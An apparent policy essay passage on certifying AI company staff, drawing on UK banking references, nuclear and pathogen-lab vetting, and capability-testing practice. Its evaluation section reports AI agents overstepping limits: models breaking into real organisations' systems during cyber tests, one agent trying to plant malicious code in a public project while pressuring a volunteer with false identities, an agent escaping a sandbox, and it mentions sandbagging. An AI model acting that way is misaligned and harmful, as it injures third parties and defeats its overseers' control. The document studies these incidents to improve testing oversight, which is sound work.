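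The answers generally cover the six years before the request. If someone manipulated a market over several years, the six years run from the end of the manipulation. Serious misconduct has no time limit, but the longer ago something happened, the less likely it is to still count as serious. An employer may be able to leave out a small, isolated act of dishonesty from many years ago.

The FCA now expects a reply to a reference request within four weeks. Until April 2026 it allowed six, but firms had complained that slow references held up recruitment, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). Some wanted the new limit to be a binding rule, but the FCA kept it as guidance to give firms flexibility.

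A reference must be accurate, fair and based on documented facts. The employee should normally have had a chance to answer any allegation it contains, perhaps during disciplinary proceedings, but the employer need not let her comment on the reference itself. Under guidance the FCA added in April, an employer should consider disclosing suspected misconduct when someone resigns before an investigation ends, provided it has done enough to verify the suspicion. But the employer has no duty under these rules to investigate, so a person who resigns early enough may still leave with a clean reference.

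The duty continues after the new employer receives the reference. If the old employer learns something that would have significantly changed its answer, it must correct the reference, generally for up to six years after the employee left. It can ask the new employer whether she still works there, and the new employer must answer. The wording seems broad enough to include corrections in the employee's favour, such as when new evidence clears her.

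A duty to correct references would fill a gap in AI. Suppose an engineer joins a rival developer, and four months later his old employer finds from its logs that he copied part of a model before he left. Under the banking rules, the old employer would have to tell the rival. Today its lawyers might well advise it to say nothing, and the rival would go on trusting him with its own models.

Some people would still be hard to check. When a contractor supplies a worker, the FCA Handbook's *SYSC 27.2 Requirements of the certification regime* lets the firm use the contractor's reference, but the firm should consider how well the contractor knows the rules and how far to trust its judgement. A foreign employer may be legally unable to reply, which the FCA takes into account if the hiring firm can show evidence, such as a legal opinion. AI developers recruit worldwide and would often need this allowance.

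The banking rules on references may soon cover far fewer people. Katten reports that under the October 2026 proposals, firms would still have to obtain references for senior managers, but no longer for staff who were previously certified.

### A certificate as a weapon against dissenters

References are useful because they follow people from job to job, but that also makes them dangerous if an employer misuses them. Suppose a tester finds that a model could help someone make a weapon. Her managers disagree, and she takes the matter to the board. Without dismissing her, the company can decide at the next renewal that it is no longer satisfied with her judgement and refuse to renew the certificate she needs to do her job. Under the banking model, that finding would appear in her references for the next six years. A trader with a bad reference can apply to many other firms, but only a handful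 of companies train frontier models, so a single finding could end the tester's career in the field.

AI companies have already given staff reason to worry about such power. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back any such shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

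The banking rules wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's terms, which restricted what employees could say about the company. The rules forbid a firm from making any agreement that limits what it can disclose in a reference, so a bank can't offer a clean reference in return for a quiet resignation. An AI scheme would need to ban both kinds of agreement. Otherwise, a developer could report freely on former staff who weren't allowed to respond.

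Even without a gagging clause, an employer and a former employee may disagree about why the employee left. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document with outside researchers for feedback, and that the company had earlier warned him over a memo to board members about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. If the banking form had applied, OpenAI would have filled it in, and his next employer would have read the company's account before hearing his.

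Written reasons are one safeguard, but the notice that section 63F requires after a refusal is a weak one. Read literally, the section requires the firm to explain the steps it proposes, such as a transfer, but not to set out its evidence that the person is unfit. Mondaq's *FAQs On Proposed Reforms To The UK Senior Managers And Certification Regime* points out that even this duty would disappear if Parliament repealed the section. An AI law should require the employer to state the evidence as well. A vindictive manager could still invent reasons, but he would have to commit to them early, and a tribunal could compare them with any praise he gave the person in earlier appraisals.

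Section 63F provides no appeal. An AI law could create an outside panel whose members understood the work and had permission to see confidential test results. If the panel could order the developer to issue a certificate, the company would have to vouch for someone it claimed not to trust, and it could deny responsibility if that person later did harm. It would be better to let the panel strike out the finding that an employee is unfit and keep it out of her references. She might still lose her post, because the company could move her to another job on the same pay, but she would keep her reputation.

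The finding should also stay out of references until the panel has ruled, since a rejected job applicant gains little from a correction six months later. A dishonest engineer could join a rival in the meantime, so the panel would have to decide within weeks. In cases about model weights, the old employer could disclose that an appeal was pending, and the new one could withhold access to its weights until the appeal ended.

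The law could also provide that a protected disclosure, meaning a report that whistleblower law shields from retaliation, never counts against fitness. This is worth having, but an employer that wants revenge will rarely cite the report. It will say that the engineer was careless or difficult to work with, or that she took confidential files to prove her case. The last charge may be true. A workable rule would protect an engineer who took the documents she reasonably needed to show a regulator, but not one who published a model's weights to prove that they were easy to steal. It would also make the employer prove that it would have refused the certificate even without the report.

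California already places a similar burden on developers. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

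SB 53's special protection covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That description fits a tester well and probably fits an approver, but an engineer who maintains storage systems might have to argue that it covers her. The employee must also report to someone the act lists, such as a manager with authority over her or the state's attorney general, and the list doesn't include journalists. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected breaches of the law. A tester who complained of poor work that was neither unlawful nor likely to cause a catastrophe might have no protection under either.

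Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a wider range of dangers, including a risk to any individual's health or safety, and it voids agreements that prevent protected disclosures. In 2006 the Court of Appeal held in a case about a reference that workers can claim for retaliation that happens after they leave. The EU's whistleblower directive treats negative references and blacklisting as retaliation, and the AI Act extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

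Lawsuits are slow, however. A tester who wins compensation after two years has spent that time away from work that changes every few months. A panel that can quickly stop an unjust reference would probably help her more than a larger award later. Neither a court nor a panel would deal with the opposite abuse, in which a company keeps certifying a brilliant engineer who ignores the rules, because he won't appeal. An inspector would have to find such cases in the company's records.

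### Limits on what employers may check

Firms that apply FIT should respect privacy and employment law, and some of their checks rely on exceptions that AI developers don't have. In Britain, many convictions become "spent" after a set time under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, and most employers must then disregard them. Special orders let financial firms consider spent convictions for some roles. Unless the government extended those orders to AI work, an AI developer in London could normally consider only unspent convictions. Data protection law also requires the developer to have a legal ground for handling criminal records. An employee's consent is a weak ground, since it is hard to refuse when her job depends on it.

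Article 10 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is stricter. A company may process data on criminal convictions only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it. A developer that introduced certificates voluntarily might therefore be allowed to check convictions in one member state but not in another. A certification law could authorise these checks, but it would have to include safeguards for the people being checked.

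California lets employers check more, but later. Under its Fair Chance Act, most employers may not ask about convictions until they have made a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer, they must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and then let the applicant respond. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority weighs convictions by much the same factors, so a developer could use one form of assessment in both places.

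Credit checks are harder to standardise. California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs, with exceptions that include jobs with access to trade secrets. That exception would probably cover an engineer who can read model weights but might not cover a tester who sees only a model's answers. The state also gives employers some legal protection when they answer reference requests without malice, which would help developers exchange frank references before any law required it.

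A developer could more easily justify using its own records of a person's work, such as access logs, test reports and disciplinary decisions. It would still have to tell staff how it uses these records and, in Britain and the EU, generally show staff their personal data on request. A tester who suspected retaliation could ask for the notes on the decision to refuse her certification, although the company might withhold some to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy.

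## Researchers who run dangerous capability tests

A low score on a capability test can come from a harmless model or a badly run test, so a developer has to look at how its testers work as well as at their results. Models broke into the systems of several organisations besides Hugging Face during cyber evaluations in 2026.

### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is testers' term for bringing out everything a model can do. It involves good prompts, working tools, enough attempts and sometimes retraining the model for the task. A determined criminal will give a model both tools and time, and a model that fails a hacking exercise after ten minutes without tools may succeed after ten hours with them.

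Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times on one task. It succeeds 12 times and fails 48 times, and in the other 40 runs a tool crashes before the model can finish. A careless tester reports a success rate of 12%. A more careful one checks that the crashes were unrelated to the model's performance, then excludes those runs and reports 20%. She might add that an attacker who could try five times would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. The release approver may see only one of these three figures, although all of them come from the same logs.

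Some developers already allow for repeated attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices, mentions results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests and flexible limits on how long the model can work in cyber tests.

Scores can also be too high, for instance when an agent finds the answer online instead of solving the problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published practices for catching this kind of cheating. Sandbagging, where a model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly, is harder to catch.

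### What 20 failed runs can show

If a model fails a task in 20 out of 20 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, so the result doesn't show that the model can't do the task. If the true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.139.

A success rate of 14% could be very dangerous, because an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need 29 failures in a row to rule out a true rate of 10% with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out a rate of 1%.

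Those figures hold only if the runs are independent and the test works. If a broken tool makes success impossible, 299 failures provide no evidence about the model. The figures also apply only to the task, prompts and tools she used.

### Models that left the test

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cyber tests. All three involved test environments belonging to Irregular, an Israeli contractor that evaluates models for frontier developers. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and find hidden information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. When the models came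 across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise.

Someone could have found the open connection by trying it. Anthropic lists validating internet access among the checks that it and Irregular missed, along with live monitoring and a more thorough review of the logs. Any competent engineer knows how to test a connection, so the problem was probably that neither company made sure someone did. Reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute for that test, because only six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed were affected. A person who read 100 at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing an affected run.

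Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces one incident to a company name that its engineers invented for an exercise without noticing that it matched a real, little-known web domain. They normally checked for such overlaps, so this looks like an individual's slip in a procedure that staff already knew. An exam on the procedure wouldn't have prevented it, but a fresh check before every run might have. That check would also catch domains registered after the test is written.

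The same contractor's error affected several developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test run by Irregular, again after the model's instructions had ruled out internet access. Meta's models were also involved, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the contractor would not say whether the problem had affected other clients.

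The accounts don't fully match. Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company had fixed the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Yet the earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and nobody noticed until July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, after scanning about 481 million transcripts.

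Certification might have prevented the Irregular incidents if it had required a named person to test the connection herself before each run. Certifying the contractor's engineers would have worked best, since one fault in their environment could affect every client. Certifying the developers' own testers would have helped only if they had insisted on proof that the environment was isolated.

The models' behaviour mattered as well. Anthropic's oldest model in the three incidents recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Another suspected this but then decided it was wrong, and the newest stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in that reading, and the differences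 between the models suggest that the set-up was only part of the cause. But Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) left the connection open on purpose so that its agents would work under conditions like those of a real attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

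Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times. The other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates are about 21% and 3%, so the choice of model seems to have made a difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online, and later agents found and used them.

AISI partly blames its own choices for what happened. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the intended limits. AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents not to use the internet in this way, and it didn't monitor the runs with purpose-built tools. A good tester might have found the faulty prompt by solving the exercise first, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and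 didn't reconsider quickly enough. Such access had been common practice in these tests, so a tester could have passed any exam of the time and still allowed it.

Certification would probably have done least to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* rightly treats this as a different failure from the contractor's misconfiguration. A tester could have checked for known ways out beforehand and found nothing wrong. A second barrier, or a monitor able to stop the run, would have been more likely to prevent the break-in.

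All these organisations were describing their own mistakes. Anthropic and AISI said they were arranging an independent review by METR, whose findings may differ from their own accounts.

### What existing standards require

The most specific rule on testers' skills is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers that sign must ensure that evaluation teams "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge". The Code lists three examples of suitable qualifications:

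- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

The Code applies these examples to teams and doesn't require each member to meet one. That makes sense for a test that needs both a virologist and a software engineer. It is less useful for certification, because a strong team can contain a weak member, who may be the one configuring the network. None of the three examples covers the ability to isolate a test, and someone with a doctorate in machine learning could be unable to tell whether a firewall is working.

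Elsewhere, the Code makes isolation a duty of the company. Signatories must sandbox their models, and outside evaluators need appropriate information security. Appendix 3 also requires a test to be accurate in its own setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. The Code suggests that developers show a test is accurate by using large enough samples and measuring statistical power, which would rule out sweeping claims based on 20 runs.

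Evaluation teams must also have enough staff, computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Irregular says it typically completes its evaluations in 48 to 72 hours. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Code's period includes designing and debugging the test, while a contractor may be running one it has already built. Even so, a three-day deadline leaves little time to check the set-up.

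Evaluation bodies have published less about the skills of individual testers. METR's (2025) example safety framework has a section on qualified evaluation teams, but METR says the framework isn't necessarily its ideal. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points to the size of the institute's team and the standing of the researchers who lead it. An employer couldn't test a job applicant against either document. CAISI's advice on cheating comes closer, because an examiner could plant an example of cheating in a set of transcripts and see whether the candidate finds it.

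### A possible certificate for testers

A hypothetical certificate for a tester could begin with a supervised evaluation of a model whose abilities other teams have already measured. The examiner would give the candidate new tasks, so that she couldn't look up the scores, and would hide several faults in the set-up, such as one that cuts the model off too early or one that lets it read the answer. She would pass if she found the important faults, reported a range that included the known success rate, and said clearly what she hadn't tested.

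The certificate should name the kind of test it covers. A person who is good at measuring hacking ability may not recognise a dangerous mistake in a laboratory protocol, and she shouldn't have to if a biologist works beside her. Requiring everyone to master both subjects would disqualify most people who can do either.

The tester should check isolation on the machine the model will use, shortly before the run. She would try to reach the outside world from that machine, confirm that the names and addresses in the exercise belong to nobody real, and set off a harmless alarm to make sure somebody responds. She must do this even if a contractor has assured her the environment is closed. When a test needs the internet, she would record why, which services the model may reach, and who will watch the run with the power to stop it.

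She would then sign a record of the configuration. SC Media proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", modelled on the records engineers keep of software changes, which list the version, the configuration and who approved it. If someone discovered a fault three months later, the developer could quickly find the runs it had affected. A signature would also answer a criticism of Irregular's account of its incidents. An expert quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that the post gave no dates or named owners for the corrective measures, so outsiders couldn't verify any improvement.

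Software could do some of this more reliably than a certified person. A program that blocked every run while the machine was online would work at any hour and wouldn't depend on anyone's memory. Developers should build such a program whether or not they adopt certificates. But it couldn't determine whether a test deserves an exception, or detect that the agent has found a way out that the program's designers never considered.

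Next, the candidate would have to show she can handle hazardous material. In biology, both the questions and the model's answers may be dangerous, so she should know who may read them, where to store them, and whom to call if an answer is more dangerous than expected. In a cyber exercise, the examiner could plant a sign, somewhere in a long transcript, that the agent had reached a real company. She would have to notice it, stop the run, preserve the logs and alert the person responsible for contacting the company.

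It is hard to notice when a model makes an attack it isn't supposed to because, as Irregular points out, ordinary monitoring tools flag the intended attacks too. Irregular's incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Noticing quickly also matters. AISI stopped its runs within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July.

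Finally, the tester would disclose any financial interest in the result. The disclosure should cover her stake in the developer as well as interests that favour a bad result, such as shares in a rival or a side business that sells safeguards. It should appear at the front of her report, where the release approver will see it. But disclosure doesn't remove the temptation to skew the result, so a colleague with less at stake could repeat a sample of her runs.

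Outside evaluators have a similar problem at the level of the firm. The European Commission defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A small contractor that earned half its revenue from one developer would have trouble meeting that standard, however honest its staff were. Its employees could truthfully declare that they held no shares in the developer and still know that the firm might lose its largest client over an unwelcome report.

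### Examining people in an unsettled field

Professional exams usually test knowledge that most practitioners accept, and capability testing has little such knowledge. In the Indian Express article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, compares AI researchers to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. "We don't know how to contain it, let alone how to safely test it," she says. If she is right, an exam might only test whether candidates can repeat their examiners' guesses, and the certificate would make those guesses look like established fact.

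In 1928 an international committee recommended protective measures for people who worked with X-rays and radium, decades before scientists understood how radiation damages DNA. Workers could learn to use lead screens and limit their hours without a complete theory. Similarly, an examiner can establish whether a tester checks the connection, counts crashed runs properly and reports an honest range, even though experts disagree about how well test scores predict real attacks. The certificate should cover only what an examiner can check, and it shouldn't imply that the holder's verdict on a model is correct.

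This reply is convincing for isolation and record-keeping, but less so for decisions about test design. AISI's open internet connection was part of an accepted procedure that had become unsafe as the models improved. If an exam had existed in 2025, candidates might well have learned to leave the connection open. Examiners would have to revise the exam after every serious incident, and testers would have to justify each risky setting again for each new model, even if they had used it safely before.

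Good examiners would also be scarce. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led its drafting say that AISI recruited leading technical staff through headhunting, pay that was unusually high for government, and a much faster hiring process. A certification body would compete for many of the same people. Developers could let senior testers examine their own colleagues, as the banking model allows, but those examiners would have learned the same habits as the candidates. An outside evaluator could sit in on some of the exams and supply the hidden faults. The evaluator would not need access to unreleased models, because the exam uses a model whose abilities are already known.

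## Engineers with access to model weights

Certification for engineers with access to model weights has to be mostly about trust. Unlike a tester who does harm unintentionally because she is bad at her job, an engineer who copies a model for a foreign government may be excellent at his, and his skill will help him hide the theft. Competence still matters, but software can catch many honest mistakes because the people making them aren't trying to evade it.

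It is also harder to settle with one check whether an engineer can be trusted, because somebody may bribe or blackmail him years later. If he hands over the weights even once, the company can't recall the copy. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in 2024 that a thief with the weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involved trade secrets but no model weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later alleged more than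 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. The indictment alleged that he pasted material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid detection.

Meanwhile, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. While he was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

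In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

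Prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). On 1 September the judge imposed 12 months minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, plus a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution.

In his August ruling, the judge described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing he called them a "systematic, brazen effort". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but the first is more worrying for a security team because the uploads went on for almost a year.

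A bank-style certificate would probably not have stopped the Google engineer. The yearly form would have asked about outside jobs, but a man who lent out his badge to fake his attendance would probably have lied on it. Renewal could also have come too late, since a certificate issued the day before his first upload would have expired 17 days after his last. Google would have had a better chance of catching him by regularly comparing his uploads, badge records and login locations.

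### What developers say about insiders

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights is the usual reference for this problem. It describes 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. RAND advised developers to start by reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up insider threat programmes, and hiring outsiders to imitate likely attackers.

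A Level 3 system can probably stop criminal gangs or insiders but not the best-equipped states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier developers at roughly that level. This outside estimate may overstate their protection against insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer promised to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request more. A certificate would cover engineers with this kind of access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, among the models deployed under ASL-3.

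Anthropic has since disclosed more about its technical controls in its February 2026 Risk Report, which describes a rule that allows only approved programs to run on company machines and a limit on how fast data can leave the network. In a breach reported in April, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a certification scheme limited to employees would not have covered the contractor.

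Business partners can also have access to model weights. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports that OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner. Staff at both companies therefore needed vetting.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that make models better, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. It explains that these insights are far harder to contain than weights, because a developer can keep weights in a few well-guarded places, while the insights are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A certificate tied to weight access would therefore leave out many people who know how to build the next model. Including them would extend certification to much of the research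 staff to address a kind of leak that few controls can prevent.

### The insider rules in the EU's Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) contains the most detailed published standard on insiders. Its definition of insider threats includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company, and accidental leaks.

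Developers that sign the Code agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably obtain that access. The checks also cover people with access to the systems that control access to those weights.

Signatories must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, limit how many people have direct access to the weights, and review the list of authorised people and software at least every six months. They keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and an alert should go off if anyone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

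However, the Code doesn't define a background check. A developer might search criminal records only once, at hiring. Nobody has to sign a statement that the engineer is fit for the role, and a later employer has no right to see the results of the check. The Code also calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" but doesn't explain it. For example, the security team might have someone pose as a recruiter, offer engineers money for internal files, and record who reports the offer. Such a test would be closer to the actual danger than a credit report, but staff would resent it if the company used it to trap people rather than train them.

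METR's template for a safety framework based on the Code excludes models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. Certification could use the same cut-off, because there is little point in vetting engineers to protect a model if anyone can download a stronger one.

### The Human Reliability Program

The closest working model for this role is the Human Reliability Program at the US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. The programme continually checks the trustworthiness and health of people with access to dangerous materials. Its rules are in Title 10, Part 712 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

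The programme covers people who work with nuclear explosives, or who have access to plutonium and enriched uranium in the quantities that need the strongest protection. It also covers people who guard or transport them, or who know the weak points in a shipment's protection. The department can add other jobs that could cause unacceptable damage. Before proposing one, a site manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary, and introduce them if practicable.

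Workers need a certificate before they can start such work, and they must renew it within 12 months. They must already hold a "Q" clearance, the US Department of Energy's equivalent of Top Secret.

| Check | What it involves | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | The supervisor assesses reliability from personal knowledge and reports concerns | Yearly |
| Medical assessment | An approved physician examines the worker's health in light of the job's duties | Yearly |
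| Psychological evaluation | An interview with a psychologist, plus a written test | Interview yearly; test at entry and every third year |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Unannounced tests, with two hours to appear | At least once every 12 months |
| Security review | A specialist goes through the worker's personnel security file | Yearly |

A site official responsible for the programme then evaluates the supervisor's review, the medical results and the drug and alcohol tests together. Some positions also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test.

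Supervisors look for signs such as deceit, recurring financial irresponsibility, unusual stress, threats and violations of security procedures. Workers must report these signs in themselves and their colleagues. They must also tell the programme's medical staff immediately about any condition that needs medication or treatment, and see them in person after five consecutive days of sick leave. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. A worker with an alcohol reading of 0.02% is sent home for at least 24 hours.

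A worker needs more than a security clearance to be certified. Even if the department has investigated a security concern and let him keep his clearance, it can consider the same concern again and refuse the certificate, with any doubt counting against him.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that a worker is unreliable must immediately take that worker off the work, cut off access to the material, and notify the responsible official within 24 hours. Temporary removal is a precaution, not a finding of unfitness, and isn't in itself a reason to cut the worker's pay. The worker gets written notice within five business days. The official can then reinstate the worker or refer the case to the site's senior federal manager, with a written explanation of why the worker no longer qualifies. The manager can reinstate the worker, order steps such as treatment, or revoke the certificate.

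A worker who loses his certificate has 20 working days to ask the manager to reconsider or to request a hearing before an administrative judge. He can bring a lawyer at his own expense, call witnesses and cross-examine the other side's witnesses. But he has to show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify restoring it, and the judge won't consider evidence that he has since reformed. Either side can ask an under secretary of the department for a final review.

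This system is much stronger than the banking one. A federal official decides whether to certify a worker, even one employed by a contractor, so employers don't make the final decision about their own staff. Workers can also keep a current certificate when they move to another of the department's sites, if the new site gives them local instruction and adds them to its testing programme.

The programme may also need renewing. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless it drew significant objections, would make Part 712 expire after five years if the department didn't extend it. Many of the department's other rules got only one year. The department gave Part 712 and the rules grouped with it longer because they protect staff, facilities, materials and information.

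### What an AI developer could borrow

Immediate removal would suit AI work well. An engineer whose account starts copying files at 3 a.m. should lose access that night, even if their certificate is still valid. Keeping the engineer on full pay during the investigation makes it easier for a manager to act on suspicion alone, and limits the harm if the engineer turns out to have been testing a backup. The hearing before an outside judge could be a model for an AI appeals panel, except that the burden of proof should fall on the company, which holds most of the records.

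The medical checks are harder to justify. A technician who is drunk or faint beside a nuclear explosive can cause a disaster in seconds, whereas an engineer who moves weights while unwell is more likely to make an error that a colleague or an automatic check can catch. American disability law generally lets employers require medical examinations of existing staff only where the job makes them necessary, and a developer would struggle to show that psychological tests are necessary for everyone who maintains its storage.

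The department can reply that illness and stress often show before any crime does, and that its programme also aims to get people treated early. That is a fair argument for offering confidential help. But if engineers had to report every prescription, one with depression might avoid seeing a doctor to keep his job.

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have lighter checks. In the United States, the FBI screens everyone who needs access to a listed pathogen or toxin, and the approval lasts up to three years. The law bars some groups, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs and most nationals of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. For the most dangerous agents, such as anthrax and Ebola, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to do so afterwards. It must have a procedure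 for staff to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The federal rules leave much of the assessment method to the laboratory.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army laboratory scientist cleared to work with anthrax, had sent them. He died in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists dispute the conclusion. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his records contained enough information to have kept him out of the job, but nobody had put it together and acted on it. An AI developer could make the same mistake if its security team, personnel department and managers kept separate files on an engineer.

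### Why most people a check flags are innocent

Suppose one engineer in 1,000 is a threat, and a check catches half of the threats but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. A group of companies that uses it on 1,000 engineers can expect to flag about 50 innocent people (5% of 999) and has an even chance of flagging the one threat. If each company refused everyone the check flagged, on average about 99 of every 100 refusals would be unjust.

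A pass is also weak evidence, since it only lowers the chance that a given engineer is a threat from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900. A developer could get nearly the same reduction in risk, without accusing anyone, by halving the number of engineers with access.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for AI companies. But the problem arises because the threat is rare, and better checks don't remove that problem. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 study for the Department of Energy, the US National Academies imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph more accurate than most of the evidence supported. If examiners set it to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail. Setting it to protect the innocent would reduce that number to 39, but eight spies would pass. The study concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for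 federal agencies to rely on when screening their employees.

Defenders of screening can answer that a flag need only lead to a closer look. If a second check had the same error rates and was independent of the first, about 9% of the people who failed both would be threats. That is a reasonable basis for an investigation, though still a poor one for ending a career. But only a quarter of the threats would fail both checks. The checks also might not be independent in practice, since nervousness can make someone do badly at both and training can help a spy do well at both.

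Screening may also deter people it would never have caught, which the arithmetic doesn't include. A would-be thief might not apply for a job with yearly reviews, or might worry about what colleagues would report. The effect could be large, but it is almost impossible to measure because a company can't count thefts that nobody attempted.

Repeating a check every year makes false alarms a bigger problem. If errors were independent from year to year, a check that flagged 5% of innocent engineers annually would flag about 23% of them at least once in five years. At renewal, reviewers should therefore look mainly for something new, such as an unexplained download or an undeclared job, instead of running the same weak test again.

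### Clearances and two-person approval

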